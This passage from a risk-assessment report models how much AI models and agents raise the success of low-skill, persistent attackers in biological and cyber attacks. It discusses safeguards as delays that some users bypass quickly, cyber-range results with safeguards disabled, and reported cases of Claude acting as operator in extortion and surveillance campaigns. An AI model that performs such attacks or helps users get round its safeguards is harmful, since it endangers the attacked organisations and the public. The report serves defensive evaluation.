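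As a sanity check, Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. There is plenty of data on these, including on people who quit, but people pursuing such goals are a poor model for people planning a mass killing.

### Do skill, persistence and intent go together?

Separate distributions for skill and persistence don't show how many people have both. The simplest assumption is independence, meaning skilled people are as likely as anyone else to persist and as likely to want to attack. There are decent arguments for both positive and negative correlations instead.

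One reason to expect skill and persistence to be positively correlated is that people try harder when they think they will succeed. Righetti compares someone who expects a project to take a year and have a 1 percent chance of success with someone who expects it to take three months and have a 20 percent chance. The second person has much more reason to begin, and to continue after a setback. Specialists are also more likely to know that a given kind of attack is possible. Persistence also builds skill, and Righetti stops the persistence estimates at two years because a science graduate who spends longer than that learning laboratory work could have obtained a doctorate. Gambetta and Hertog found that engineers are overrepresented among violent Islamists, which also suggests a positive correlation, at least for members of groups.

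On the other hand, skilled people usually have careers, income and colleagues, so they have more to lose and more people who might notice what they are doing. They may recognise a hopeless plan within a week, while a novice who doesn't understand the difficulty keeps going for months. They also need less time. Someone who finishes in a month never shows whether he would have worked for a year, so he looks impatient in the records.

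Incomplete records can even make skill and persistence look negatively correlated when they are independent. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 starters are skilled and 100 are persistent, and that the traits are independent, so 10 people have both. If people come to public attention only when they are skilled, persistent or both, the records contain 190 people. Only 10 of the 100 persistent people are skilled, compared with all of the other 90. An assessor looking only at these records would wrongly conclude that persistent attackers are less likely than others to be skilled.

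The 1,000-starter example shows how much the correlation matters. The log-spread is still 1.5, and we suppose that 50 of the starters are skilled.

| The 50 skilled starters | Their median time | Skilled people who last 180 days | All starters who last 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| More persistent than the rest | 30 days | 5.8 | 31 |
| Equally persistent | 10 days | 1.3 | 27 |
| Less persistent | 5 days | 0.4 | 26 |

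The number of people who last 180 days hardly changes from row to row, so even perfect data on persistence alone would not show which row is correct. But the number who are both skilled and persistent varies by a factor of about fourteen. If a project requires both, these few people could account for most of the expected successes.

Righetti assumes that specialists and novices persist equally, partly because the survey respondents saw only minor differences between them, but gives the two groups different rates of intent. Righetti's central estimate is that 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would attempt an epidemic attack in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million science graduates. In the model, about 22,000 of the specialists and 100,000 of the graduates are capable of carrying out the technical and practical work. The specialists would therefore produce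 about twice as many capable attackers as the graduates. If both groups had the graduates' lower rate, the specialists would produce only about a fifth as many. The tenfold difference in intent thus determines which group appears to be the main threat, but it is a judgement supported by very few cases and by arguments like those above.

Success at the steps within a project is also correlated, because someone who is good at one step tends to be good at the next. Righetti puts the chance of overcoming practical problems, such as avoiding detection, at about 20 percent for novices in general, but argues for raising it to 50 percent for the few who have already succeeded in the laboratory. However, the model's table uses 26 percent and the summary uses 33 percent. A correction made only by judgement is easy to lose between tables. Including the correlation in the model as a separate parameter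 would let readers see it and change it.

The evidence can't establish the sign of the correlation between skill and persistence, so an assessor should run the model with a positive, a zero and a negative value. If all three runs lead to the same decision, the assessor can make it without knowing the sign.

### Using expert judgement where the data end

At this stage, an assessor has no data on the number of starters, the log-spread, the correlation or the chance of passing the hardest step. The assessor has to ask experts to estimate these inputs, and experts disagree much more on some kinds of question than on others.

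For their ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. The experts gave estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop led by superforecasters, and then estimated again. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors, the attempts each would make and the damage, than about the probability of success at each step. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the experts considered more capable AI systems, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

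Murray and colleagues point out that this pattern may exist only because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The pattern therefore may not mean that an assessor should worry most about N and A in the risk formula. The scale of measurement also matters. If one expert puts a chance at 0.1 percent and another at 1 percent, their estimates are less than one percentage point apart, but the difference changes the expected harm by a factor of ten.

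In biology, too, experts disagree widely about probabilities. In the survey that Righetti used, estimates of the chance of laboratory success differed by several orders of magnitude. When Righetti asked a smaller group of six experts and five superforecasters to review the finished model, the typical range spanned only about one order of magnitude for the number of people with the relevant education and money, about two for the yearly chance of an epidemic, and about three for expected deaths.

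The two studies define "actors" differently, and recognizing this makes them easier to reconcile. Righetti starts with people who have certain qualifications and enough money, whom universities and statistical agencies count, and treats intent separately. Murray and colleagues ask about active attackers, so their estimate already includes uncertainty about intent. Splitting N into the number of people who could attack and the share who would try does not remove the uncertainty, but it shows where it comes from. It also saves experts from estimating a population size that a census can supply.

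Agreement among experts can be misleading. The median estimates of Righetti's 11 reviewers were close to Righetti's own, but the reviewers had read Righetti's estimates in a draft before giving theirs, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. Each reviewer's range was supposed to cover 90 percent of the possibilities, but some ranges didn't overlap, so at least one of those reviewers was probably too confident. Murray and colleagues also found that confidence varied widely among their experts. Some gave wide ranges when their estimates were far from everyone else's, as one would hope, but for others the width of the range was almost unrelated to how far their estimates were from the rest.

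Murray and colleagues also used an AI model to simulate five experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70 percent lower, and its answers varied less. An assessor who relied on simulated experts alone might therefore get a narrow range around a low number for the inputs that are hardest to check.

Murray and colleagues combine the human answers by choosing one expert at random, drawing a value for each term from that expert's ranges, multiplying the values, and repeating the process many times. Taking every value from the same expert matters because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to be persistent, and mixing one expert's count with another's success rate would produce a combination that neither expert believes.

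When experts disagree widely, showing the result for each expert and the reasons for the difference is more informative than averaging their estimates. If one expert thinks that 2 people a year will last 180 days and another thinks 200 people will, the ordinary average is 101 and the geometric mean is 20. Neither expert believes either number, and the choice of average changes the estimated risk fivefold.

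Experts also find it hard to estimate rare extremes by intuition, and Murray and colleagues recommend modeling tails separately. Most experts will find it easier to say how many of 1,000 starters would still be working after a given time than to estimate a log-spread. If an expert says that 500 would last 10 days and 10 would last 180, a lognormal fitted to those answers has a log-spread of about 1.24, and about two people would last a year. The assessor can then ask whether that last figure sounds right. If the expert thinks it should be five, either the original answers don't fit together or a lognormal is the wrong shape.

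## Calculating how much a model helps a low-skill, determined user

With a persistence distribution, an assessor can estimate how many more people would succeed because an AI model is available. Clymer and colleagues provide an equation for this, in which the model adds risk by saving time, so that people who would otherwise have quit can finish a project.

### The uplift equation

The equation compares a world in which novices can use an AI model with its safeguards to one in which the developer never released it:

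Uplift = a × D × ∫ [s(t) − n(t)] × f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from each success. The time-cost curves s(t) and n(t) give the chance of success for someone who spends time t, with the safeguarded AI model (s) or without any AI model (n). The persistence density f(t) describes how common it is for people to stop at about time t. The integral multiplies the gain in the chance of success at each length of time by the share of people who spend that long, and adds up the results.

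Equation 2 in the paper by Clymer and colleagues contains a misprint. They define existing risk as the risk with no AI model deployed, but the equation calculates it from the curve for an AI model without safeguards. By their definitions, it should use n(t), the curve without AI. An assessor who copied the printed equation would subtract the risk of an unprotected AI model from the risk of a protected one. Because safeguards can only slow people down in this approach, every AI model would appear to prevent harm.

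We can apply the equation to the 1,000 starters from the previous section, who work for a median of 10 days, with either a wide spread (a log-spread of 1.5) or a narrow one (1.0). The project takes 180 days without AI and 90 with an unprotected AI model. For simplicity, we assume that everyone who lasts long enough to finish succeeds, and that nobody else does.

With the wide spread, the number of finishers rises from 27 to 71. People who quit before day 90 fail with or without the AI model, and people who would have lasted 180 days finish either way, so all of the uplift comes from the 44 who would have quit in between. With the narrow spread, there are only 12 such people, so the number of finishers rises from 2 to 14.

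The median starter quits on day 10 in every version of this example, so a study of typical users would find no uplift. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with a similar result. The median score was zero with both of the AI models it compared, and a few participants accounted for the whole difference between the models.

### Safeguards as added time

Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards in time, the same unit as persistence. The developer pays a group of people, called a *red team*, to test the safeguards by trying to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long this takes. The developer also converts account bans into time by estimating how long a ban would delay someone.

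These delays shift the time-cost curve to the right. Suppose a novice makes two requests a day to an unprotected AI model and finishes after 90 days and 180 requests. If he needs an extra 45 days to get the same 180 answers from the protected version, he finishes on day 135.

| | Wide spread | Narrow spread |
|---|---|---|
| Finishers without AI (180 days) | 27 | 2 |
| Finishers with unprotected AI (90 days) | 71 | 14 |
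| Finishers with safeguarded AI (135 days) | 41 | 5 |
| Uplift without safeguards | 44 more, or 2.6 times as many | 12 more, or 7.3 times as many |
| Uplift with safeguards | 14 more, or 1.5 times as many | 3 more, or 2.4 times as many |

The ratios come from unrounded figures. The safeguards remove about two-thirds of the uplift with the wide spread and more than three-quarters with the narrow one, because the same delay makes more people give up when few of them are very patient.

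Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out of their cyber models but suggest a simpler method, which is to represent them with a single probability that an attacker gets full access. In this example, that probability would be 32 percent for the wide spread and 22 percent for the narrow one, even though the safeguards are identical. An assessor therefore can't measure it once and apply it to every group of attackers.

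The average delay can also mislead, because it can understate the effect of people who get past safeguards quickly. Clymer and colleagues treat the delay as a random variable, since some people get through much faster than others. Suppose that half of the starters lose no time and the other half lose 90 days. The average is still 45 days, but the number of finishers rises from 41 to 49 with the wide spread, and from 5 to 8 with the narrow one.

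A very long delay can make the calculated uplift negative. If safeguards added 120 days, the project would take 210 days with AI, and the equation would give 21 finishers, fewer than the 27 who finish without AI. In practice, most people would stop using the model and return to the 180-day route, so an assessor should normally set the uplift to zero in such cases. The actual uplift could be negative only if people wasted weeks on a model that kept refusing them.

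Clymer and colleagues note that measures elsewhere in society, such as fixing vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, would reduce an attack's chance of success or the damage it does if it succeeds, rather than adding to the time it takes.

### Relative and absolute uplift

*Relative uplift* is the ratio of successes with AI to successes without it, and *absolute uplift* is the difference between them. In the example, relative uplift is larger with the narrow spread (7.3 versus 2.6), while absolute uplift is larger with the wide spread (44 versus 12). An analyst could therefore defend either population as the one the AI model made more dangerous.

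Righetti's estimates show the same problem with groups of different skill levels. They concern a hypothetical AI model that could coach people through laboratory work and planning.

| Group | People | Share able to do the laboratory work | Ratio | Gain in percentage points | Extra people able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 2 | 20 | 30,000 |
| Bachelor's degrees in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 11 | 10 | 2 million |
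| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 million |

The specialists gain the most in percentage points but the least by either of the other measures. These figures are one researcher's judgements about a future system, but the ranking would depend on the measure even if they were exact.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of AI and biological risk, argues that the relative uplift for states and other well-resourced groups may be small because they are already capable. But even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff and advanced equipment. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users.

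Absolute uplift is more useful than relative uplift for deciding whether to release an AI model, because harm depends on how many attacks succeed. Relative uplift is easier to estimate when nobody knows the baseline, but it can make a trivial risk look alarming or a serious one look modest. Righetti estimates that the hypothetical AI model would raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. This sevenfold relative increase is an absolute increase of less than one percentage point, or about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The 90 percent range for the estimate with AI is 0.15 to 13 percent, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI.

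### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their equation, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". They mean that an assessor can choose inputs that overstate the risk.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Novices need at least two weeks to succeed | AI shortens a project to days | Too low |
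| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | AI attracts new people, or attempts follow a publicised attack | Too low, at least in some months |
| Attempts are independent | One person's success inspires or helps others | Too low in bad years |
| AI affects risk only through the time a project takes | AI also changes motives, targets or damage | Usually too low |
| Safeguards don't change what novices ask, or in what order | People drop the requests that get refused, or move to another AI model | Could go either way |
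| Novices need a fixed number of answers per day | Some people benefit from many answers at once | Too low, unless the number is an upper limit |

Most of these failures make the estimate too low, so the equation isn't conservative by itself. An assessor has to choose cautious inputs, for example by assuming more attempts than the records suggest. But Clymer and colleagues warn that combining many cautious choices would expose developers to false alarms and unnecessary restrictions.

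The two-week minimum becomes harder to defend as AI models improve. It works well for a project that takes months, and a project that long also gives the developer time to react. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues made all the safeguards fail at once. Yearly risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit because most novices still had a lot of work to do, so a developer who could respond within a month would have acted in time. That result depends on invented settings, and they say a developer probably couldn't respond fast enough to a threat that needs only a little help from AI.

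### New starters and longer attempts

The assumption of a fixed number of attempts is probably the most important one to relax. If an AI model makes a project look feasible, people who would never have considered it may try it. Righetti allows for this by doubling the yearly rate at which science graduates and less educated people try (from 0.03 to 0.06 per million for the graduates), while leaving the specialists' rate unchanged. Multiplying Righetti's rounded figures for the number of people, the share able to do the laboratory work and the share who would try gives the expected number of capable people who try each year, which rises from about 0.02 to 0.19. The higher rates of trying account for half of that increase.

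A small rise in the number of starters can greatly increase uplift. Suppose the safeguarded AI model attracts 200 more starters, who are as persistent as the original 1,000. With the wide spread, the number of finishers rises from 41 to 50. Without AI there would still be only 27, so the 20 percent increase in starters raises the uplift by more than half, from 14 to 23.

The newcomers may be less committed, though, because the prospect of an easy project attracted them. If their median were 5 days instead of 10, about 3 of the 200 would finish instead of 8.

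AI could also change how long people continue. Someone who makes visible progress each week has more reason to go on than someone who is stuck, but the equation leaves this out by using the same persistence distribution with and without AI. If progress raises median persistence from 10 days to 15, the number of finishers with the safeguarded AI model rises from 41 to 71, the same as with no safeguards, because the safeguards make the project 50 percent longer and people are willing to work 50 percent longer. With the narrow spread, the number also returns to its level without safeguards, which is 14.

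Refusals could have the opposite effect by discouraging people. If the median fell from 10 days to 8, the number of finishers with the wide spread would drop to 30, only 3 more than without AI. Safeguards may therefore work partly by making people give up, which a red team can't measure because its members are professionals with a financial reason to continue.

Nobody has measured either effect among attackers. An assessor can still test how much they matter by running the calculation with a higher and a lower median. In this example, changing the median by a few days moves the uplift from 3 to 44, a larger change than removing the safeguards causes.

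### Estimates for cybercrime

Cybercrime researchers have produced two sets of estimates that compare attackers at different skill levels. Murray and colleagues built nine risk models that together cover every tier from OC1 amateurs to OC5 states. They set a baseline for each risk model, then estimated how the four terms of the risk formula would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI model that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty.

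In the seven models where AI raised expected harm, the increase was largest for OC1 amateurs who trick people with fraudulent messages, since AI can write convincing personal emails and gather information about the recipients. But neither low nor high tiers had a consistent advantage. The number of attempts per attacker, the term closest to persistence, was never the main source of change.

Expected harm fell in the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason given is that AI tools could mislead or hinder attackers. Another is how the estimates were combined. Murray and colleagues relied only on simulated experts for eight of the nine models, and those experts often gave ranges that were too narrow.

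The researchers convert estimates of quantities into an average by adding the lowest value, four times the best guess and the highest value, then dividing by six. In an invented example, the baseline number of attackers has a best guess of 10 and a range of 0 to 100, which gives an average of 23. A simulated expert who thinks AI will attract more attackers raises the best guess to 12 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20. The average falls to 12, so AI appears to nearly halve the number of attackers even though the expert predicted an increase.

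The comparison between tiers is therefore weak evidence. Human experts also assessed one of the scenarios, and they expected far larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimates for "current" AI are also out of date. They are based on a model that solves 55 percent of the problems in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, whereas Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93 percent by July 2026.

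Anterola and colleagues reach a clearer result about low-skill attackers. They estimate how much more harm attackers in each tier would cause per year if the public had unrestricted access to an AI model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Attacker tiers | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1–AT2 | $260 billion | $49.65 billion | 19% |
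| AT3 | $150 billion | $18.00 billion | 12% |
| AT4–AT5 | $90 billion | $0.25 billion | 0.3% |
| All | $500 billion | $67.90 billion | 14% |

The two lowest tiers account for 73 percent of the added harm. Anterola and colleagues call this a modeling choice because they had no independent figures for the ten attack types that make up the $500 billion baseline, so raising one meant lowering another. If they had moved $100 billion from the lowest two tiers to AT3 and kept the percentage increases the same, each group would have contributed about $30 billion.

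The calculation also covers only additional attacks. For AT1 account theft, AI increases the number of attacks by 20 percent, and the new attacks succeed 12 percent of the time. Existing attackers could presumably use the same AI model, but the calculation keeps their success rate at 10 percent. If existing attackers in the lowest three tiers matched the newcomers' success rates, the added harm would rise by about $96 billion, more than doubling the total.

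The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives defenders, which biases the estimate in the other direction. Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature against the simple attacks that dominate the lowest tiers, although they cite no measurements. If it cancelled out all the added harm from those tiers, $18.25 billion of added harm would remain. So the conclusion that public access adds substantial harm is more reliable than the conclusion that low-skill attackers cause most of it.

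In the highest tiers, new attackers mostly fail. The estimated success rate for AI-assisted newcomers attempting AT4 attacks is 1 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for experienced attackers already in that tier. AI may lead a novice to attempt a difficult attack without giving him everything he needs to carry it out.

### Bottleneck steps

A *bottleneck* is a step that stops most people who reach it. Help with other steps makes little difference while the bottleneck remains. Suppose a novice attempting a five-step project has an 80 percent chance of completing each of the first four steps, but only a 1 percent chance of completing the fifth.

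| Help from AI | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Makes the four easier steps certain | 1% |
| Raises the hardest step to 10% | 4.1% |
| Both | 10% |

Perfect help with four of the five steps adds only 0.6 percentage points to the user's chance of success. Once something else has raised the chance of completing the hardest step to 10 percent, the same help adds almost 6 points. An AI model that seemed nearly harmless at release could therefore become dangerous when a different tool makes the hardest step easier, even if the model never changes.

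Researchers in both fields have argued that evaluations should concentrate on these steps. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, used incident data and expert interviews to find the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers. They propose judging an AI model by how much it reduces these requirements, rather than by its score on a general hacking test. For biology, *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) divides an attack into six steps and rates the first three as easy and two of the last three as very hard. It concludes that AI's effect on the later steps probably matters more. The ratings are rough judgements, but the argument holds as long as the later steps are much harder than the early ones.

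*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that AI mainly gives lone actors information and help with troubleshooting, while their lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Anterola and colleagues similarly argue that large gains in the information stages of a biological project may barely change the overall chance of success.

Some stages have several possible routes, and an attacker needs only one of them to work, so a bottleneck at such a stage is less reassuring than it sounds. With three independent routes that each have a 5 percent chance of success, someone who can try them all has a 14 percent chance of getting through. An assessor who models only one route would underestimate that chance by a factor of almost three. New laboratory automation could also let AI help with some physical problems that it can't help with now.

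A real bottleneck limits the value of persistence too, because the time-cost curve levels off. In the 1,000-starter example, suppose everyone who finishes the work faces one last step that only 1 in 100 can complete, however long they try. With the wide spread, unprotected AI raises the expected number of successes from 0.27 to 0.71. Relative uplift is still 2.6, but absolute uplift has fallen from 44 to 0.44. A test that covered everything except the last step would show the same ratio but not the hundredfold drop in risk.

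A determined person is much more likely to succeed if he can keep trying the hard step. With a 1 percent chance on each try and one try a week, he has about a 41 percent chance of succeeding within a year, assuming the tries are independent and he can tell when he has failed. If AI let him try three times a week, his chance would rise to about 79 percent, even if he got no better at the step.

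## When AI agents supply the skill the user lacks

The calculations so far are for an AI model that advises a person who still has to do the work. With an AI agent, the user sets a goal, and the agent runs programs, reads the results and tries something else when a step fails. The user's own ability no longer matters on any step the agent can complete.

In the abstract ten-step project, an expert with a 90 percent chance of completing each step is more than 350 times as likely to finish as a novice with a 50 percent chance. Suppose both now use an agent that has a 95 percent chance of completing each of nine steps, leaving one for the user. The expert then finishes 57 percent of the time and the novice 32 percent, so the expert is only about 1.8 times as likely to finish, even though the novice's own skill hasn't changed.

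Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk users. The two groups now differ in "orchestration", roughly how well they set up AI systems to work together. Orchestration is also a skill, but ready-made software can supply some of it.

### Results on simulated networks

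Evaluators test agents on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that an agent tries to take over from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anterola and colleagues collected the results up to April 2026.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
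| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had only a tenth of the other models' computing budget. The samples are also small, so two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from 3 to 56 percent. The AI Security Institute first reported three complete attacks for Mythos Preview rather than six.

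When the user is a novice, the number of attacks an agent completes matters far more than the average number of steps it completes. A professional can take over when an agent stops halfway, but the agent is nearly useless to someone who can't tell why it got stuck.

The institute then built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had compromised it in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, with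 medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

Even 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74 percent. But the $168 cost is only about a sixth of the budget Murray and colleagues allow an OC1 amateur for a whole operation.

The test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Because the safeguards were off, the result shows what the model can do but is weak evidence of what a member of the public could get it to do.

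The absence of defenders probably matters most for slow attacks. If a security team had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the intruder each hour, a 15.4-hour attack would escape notice about 45 percent of the time and a 42.6-hour attack about 11 percent. On a defended network, the newer model's speed could therefore matter much more than the money it saves.

Tests on real software and hardware gave more mixed results. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite. GPT-6 Astra did worse on the Medium challenges than on the Hard ones, so the ratings are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an agent.

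### Cybercriminals who use agents

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one cybercriminal who used its model Claude as both a consultant and an active operator in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The two men convicted in the LockBit cases each took two years or more to carry out at least 12 successful attacks, a difference in pace of more than thirtyfold. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic counted organisations attacked, not ransoms paid, and all three men drew attention partly because they were prolific.

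Newer cases are larger, but it is less clear that one person was responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, attackers took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a software provider (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*). CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's finding that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". An assessor should probably count this as one successful attack with a high H rather than 200 attacks.

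The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes another operation, which ran "agent swarms" against about fifty organisations. Anthropic uses the word "actor" for groups as well as individuals, so this operator may not have been alone. The clearest example of one person doing a team's work is a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. However, Anthropic believes he was working with the state intelligence service, so he isn't a lone actor.

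The headline of Riley (2026), *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, overstates what these cases show. A long list of victims is evidence that the attacker can work at volume, but not that they could break into a well-guarded defence network, as attackers in the top actor tiers can.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show what a typical criminal does with an agent. Almost none of them involved Anthropic's most capable models, so they are better evidence of what a few people managed with weaker models than of the most one person can do.

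Other evidence suggests that the use of agents is spreading. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers have been using agent software that others wrote for security testing. The NCSC found that these tools work faster than people and search more thoroughly, but exploit only familiar weaknesses. As with terrorist plots, a rise in AI-assisted attacks need not mean more attacks overall. Three weeks before that report, officials had not yet observed an increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

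The share of cybercriminals who have adopted AI is harder to establish. Anthropic's banned accounts cover only people who used Claude and were caught. Underground forums include non-users, but counting posts about AI would miss members who use it without mentioning it. The share of users would also understate AI's reach. One seller in Anthropic's 2025 report offered AI-generated ransomware as a service, so his customers could benefit from AI without using it.

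### What the person still supplies

An AI agent still needs a person to want the attack and pick the target. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals, although a cheap and easy attack may tempt people whose intent is weak. Anthropic found that in a state-linked espionage campaign in 2025, human operators chose the victims and reviewed the AI's work at several points, even though the AI did most of the hacking.

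Access to a capable model is probably the most important remaining barrier. Developers can refuse requests and ban accounts, but those controls don't work reliably on open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The Decoder reports that such models match the cyber performance of the best closed models from four months earlier, at a much lower price. If that gap held, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by about March 2027. The gap may not hold, because the comparison covers progress only up to February 2026. The AI Security Institute warns that the comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps since then. Criminals can also buy access to closed models from illegal resellers.

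An attacker also has to avoid arrest, and agents may make this harder. The NCSC describes the current tools as noisy and easy to detect. Having more victims also gives investigators more chances to identify the attacker. If each victim had an independent 2 percent chance of leading police to the attacker, someone with fifty victims would have a 64 percent chance of being identified.

Finally, the person has to stay with the project, which means continuing to pay, finding another model after a ban and responding when the agent needs a decision. These tasks take far less time than learning to break into networks, so the persistence distribution means something different when an agent supplies the skill.

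### When the agent does the persisting

The uplift equation measures persistence in the attacker's own time. An agent that works for 15 hours may need only one hour of his attention. The table uses the same 1,000 starters, with a median persistence of 10 days, and again assumes that everyone who lasts long enough succeeds.

| Time the project takes the person | Finishers, wide spread | Finishers, narrow spread |
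|---|---|---|
| 180 days, without AI | 27 | 2 |
| 90 days, with a chatbot | 71 | 14 |
| 10 days, with an agent that needs frequent help | 500 | 500 |
| 2 days, with an agent that needs little help | 858 | 946 |

Without AI, the wide population produces about thirteen times as many finishers as the narrow one. With the most independent agent, the wide population produces slightly fewer than the narrow one, because more of its members quit within two days. The patient people in the tail account for every finisher without AI, but only about 3 percent of finishers with this agent. An assessor would therefore learn more from studying how many people start than from estimating the tail, but the terrorism and cybercrime records don't include that number.

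Agents could also lengthen criminal careers by taking over much of the dull work that makes people burn out. Nobody has shown that people who use agents stay in crime longer, but an assessor who takes dropout rates from older forum data should at least test a lower rate.

An agent's persistence depends on how much money its user will spend. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget on The Last Ones from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. The relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in spending added about the same amount. Clymer and colleagues call the persistence distribution "willingness to pay", and for agents the term is literal, because an assessor needs to know the user's budget to predict how long the agent will keep trying.

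### When attack volume follows the computing budget

If agents carry out the attempts, spending can replace both the number of people (N) and the attempts each makes (A) in the risk formula:

Expected harm per year = (B ÷ c) × P × H

Here B is the total that attackers spend on running agents in a year, and c is the cost of one attempt. Anterola and colleagues raise this possibility as a limitation of their cyber model, which treats extra attacks as a fraction of the existing number. If attack volume comes to depend on AI capability instead of the number of attackers, their model will underestimate it.

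An invented example shows how this changes which attackers matter. A hundred amateurs have $1,000 each, and one offender has $500,000.

| Method | Attempts by 100 amateurs | Attempts by one rich offender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 10 attempts per person | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| Agents at $200 per attempt | 500 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Agents at $50 per attempt | 2,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |

When people work by hand, the rich offender makes 1 percent of the attempts, and deterring half of the amateurs would cut the total almost in half. With agents, he makes 83 percent, and deterring the same amateurs would cut the total by only 8 percent. A fall in price from $200 to $50 quadruples the number of attacks, even with no new attackers. Prices can fall quickly. On Zero Energy, the median cost of a successful run fell by 61 percent from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

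Spending determines the number of attempts only until another resource, such as the offender's time, runs out. If each attempt still needs two hours of his attention and he works 1,000 hours a year, he can make at most 500 attempts, whatever the price. If an agent reduced those two hours to 12 minutes, his limit would rise to 5,000. The limit therefore depends heavily on how much of the work the person must still do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations in the 2025 campaign. If the same shares applied to working hours, each operator could handle five to ten times as many operations.

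The average harm from each success may fall as volume rises. Suppose one attempt in ten brings in money. An attack that costs $5,000 in labour is worthwhile only if a success yields at least $50,000. At $200 an attempt, $2,000 is enough, so smaller organisations become worth attacking. An assessor who multiplies the new number of attacks by the old H will overstate the harm.

Someone who wants to kill people with a cyberattack has no such income to spend, but the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice would pay for nearly 180 runs on Zero Energy at the median cost. An assessment of current agents should therefore include amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, a scenario that SaferAI left out. It should separately estimate how often safeguards and active defenders would stop them.

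### Why physical projects still depend on the person

An agent can carry out a cyberattack entirely through software, but in most physical projects someone still has to obtain materials and work with them. Suppose four of the ten steps in the abstract project are physical. If an agent completes each of the other six with 95 percent reliability and a novice has a 50 percent chance at each physical step, the novice finishes the project about 5 percent of the time. If the agent could do all ten steps, that figure would be about 60 percent.

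He also cannot multiply his attempts by spending more on computing. Each physical attempt uses materials and time, and may expose him to discovery. For now, the number of attempts still scales with the number of people, and the persistence distribution keeps its original meaning. The next section covers laboratory trials with volunteers that test how much AI advice helps with the manual work.

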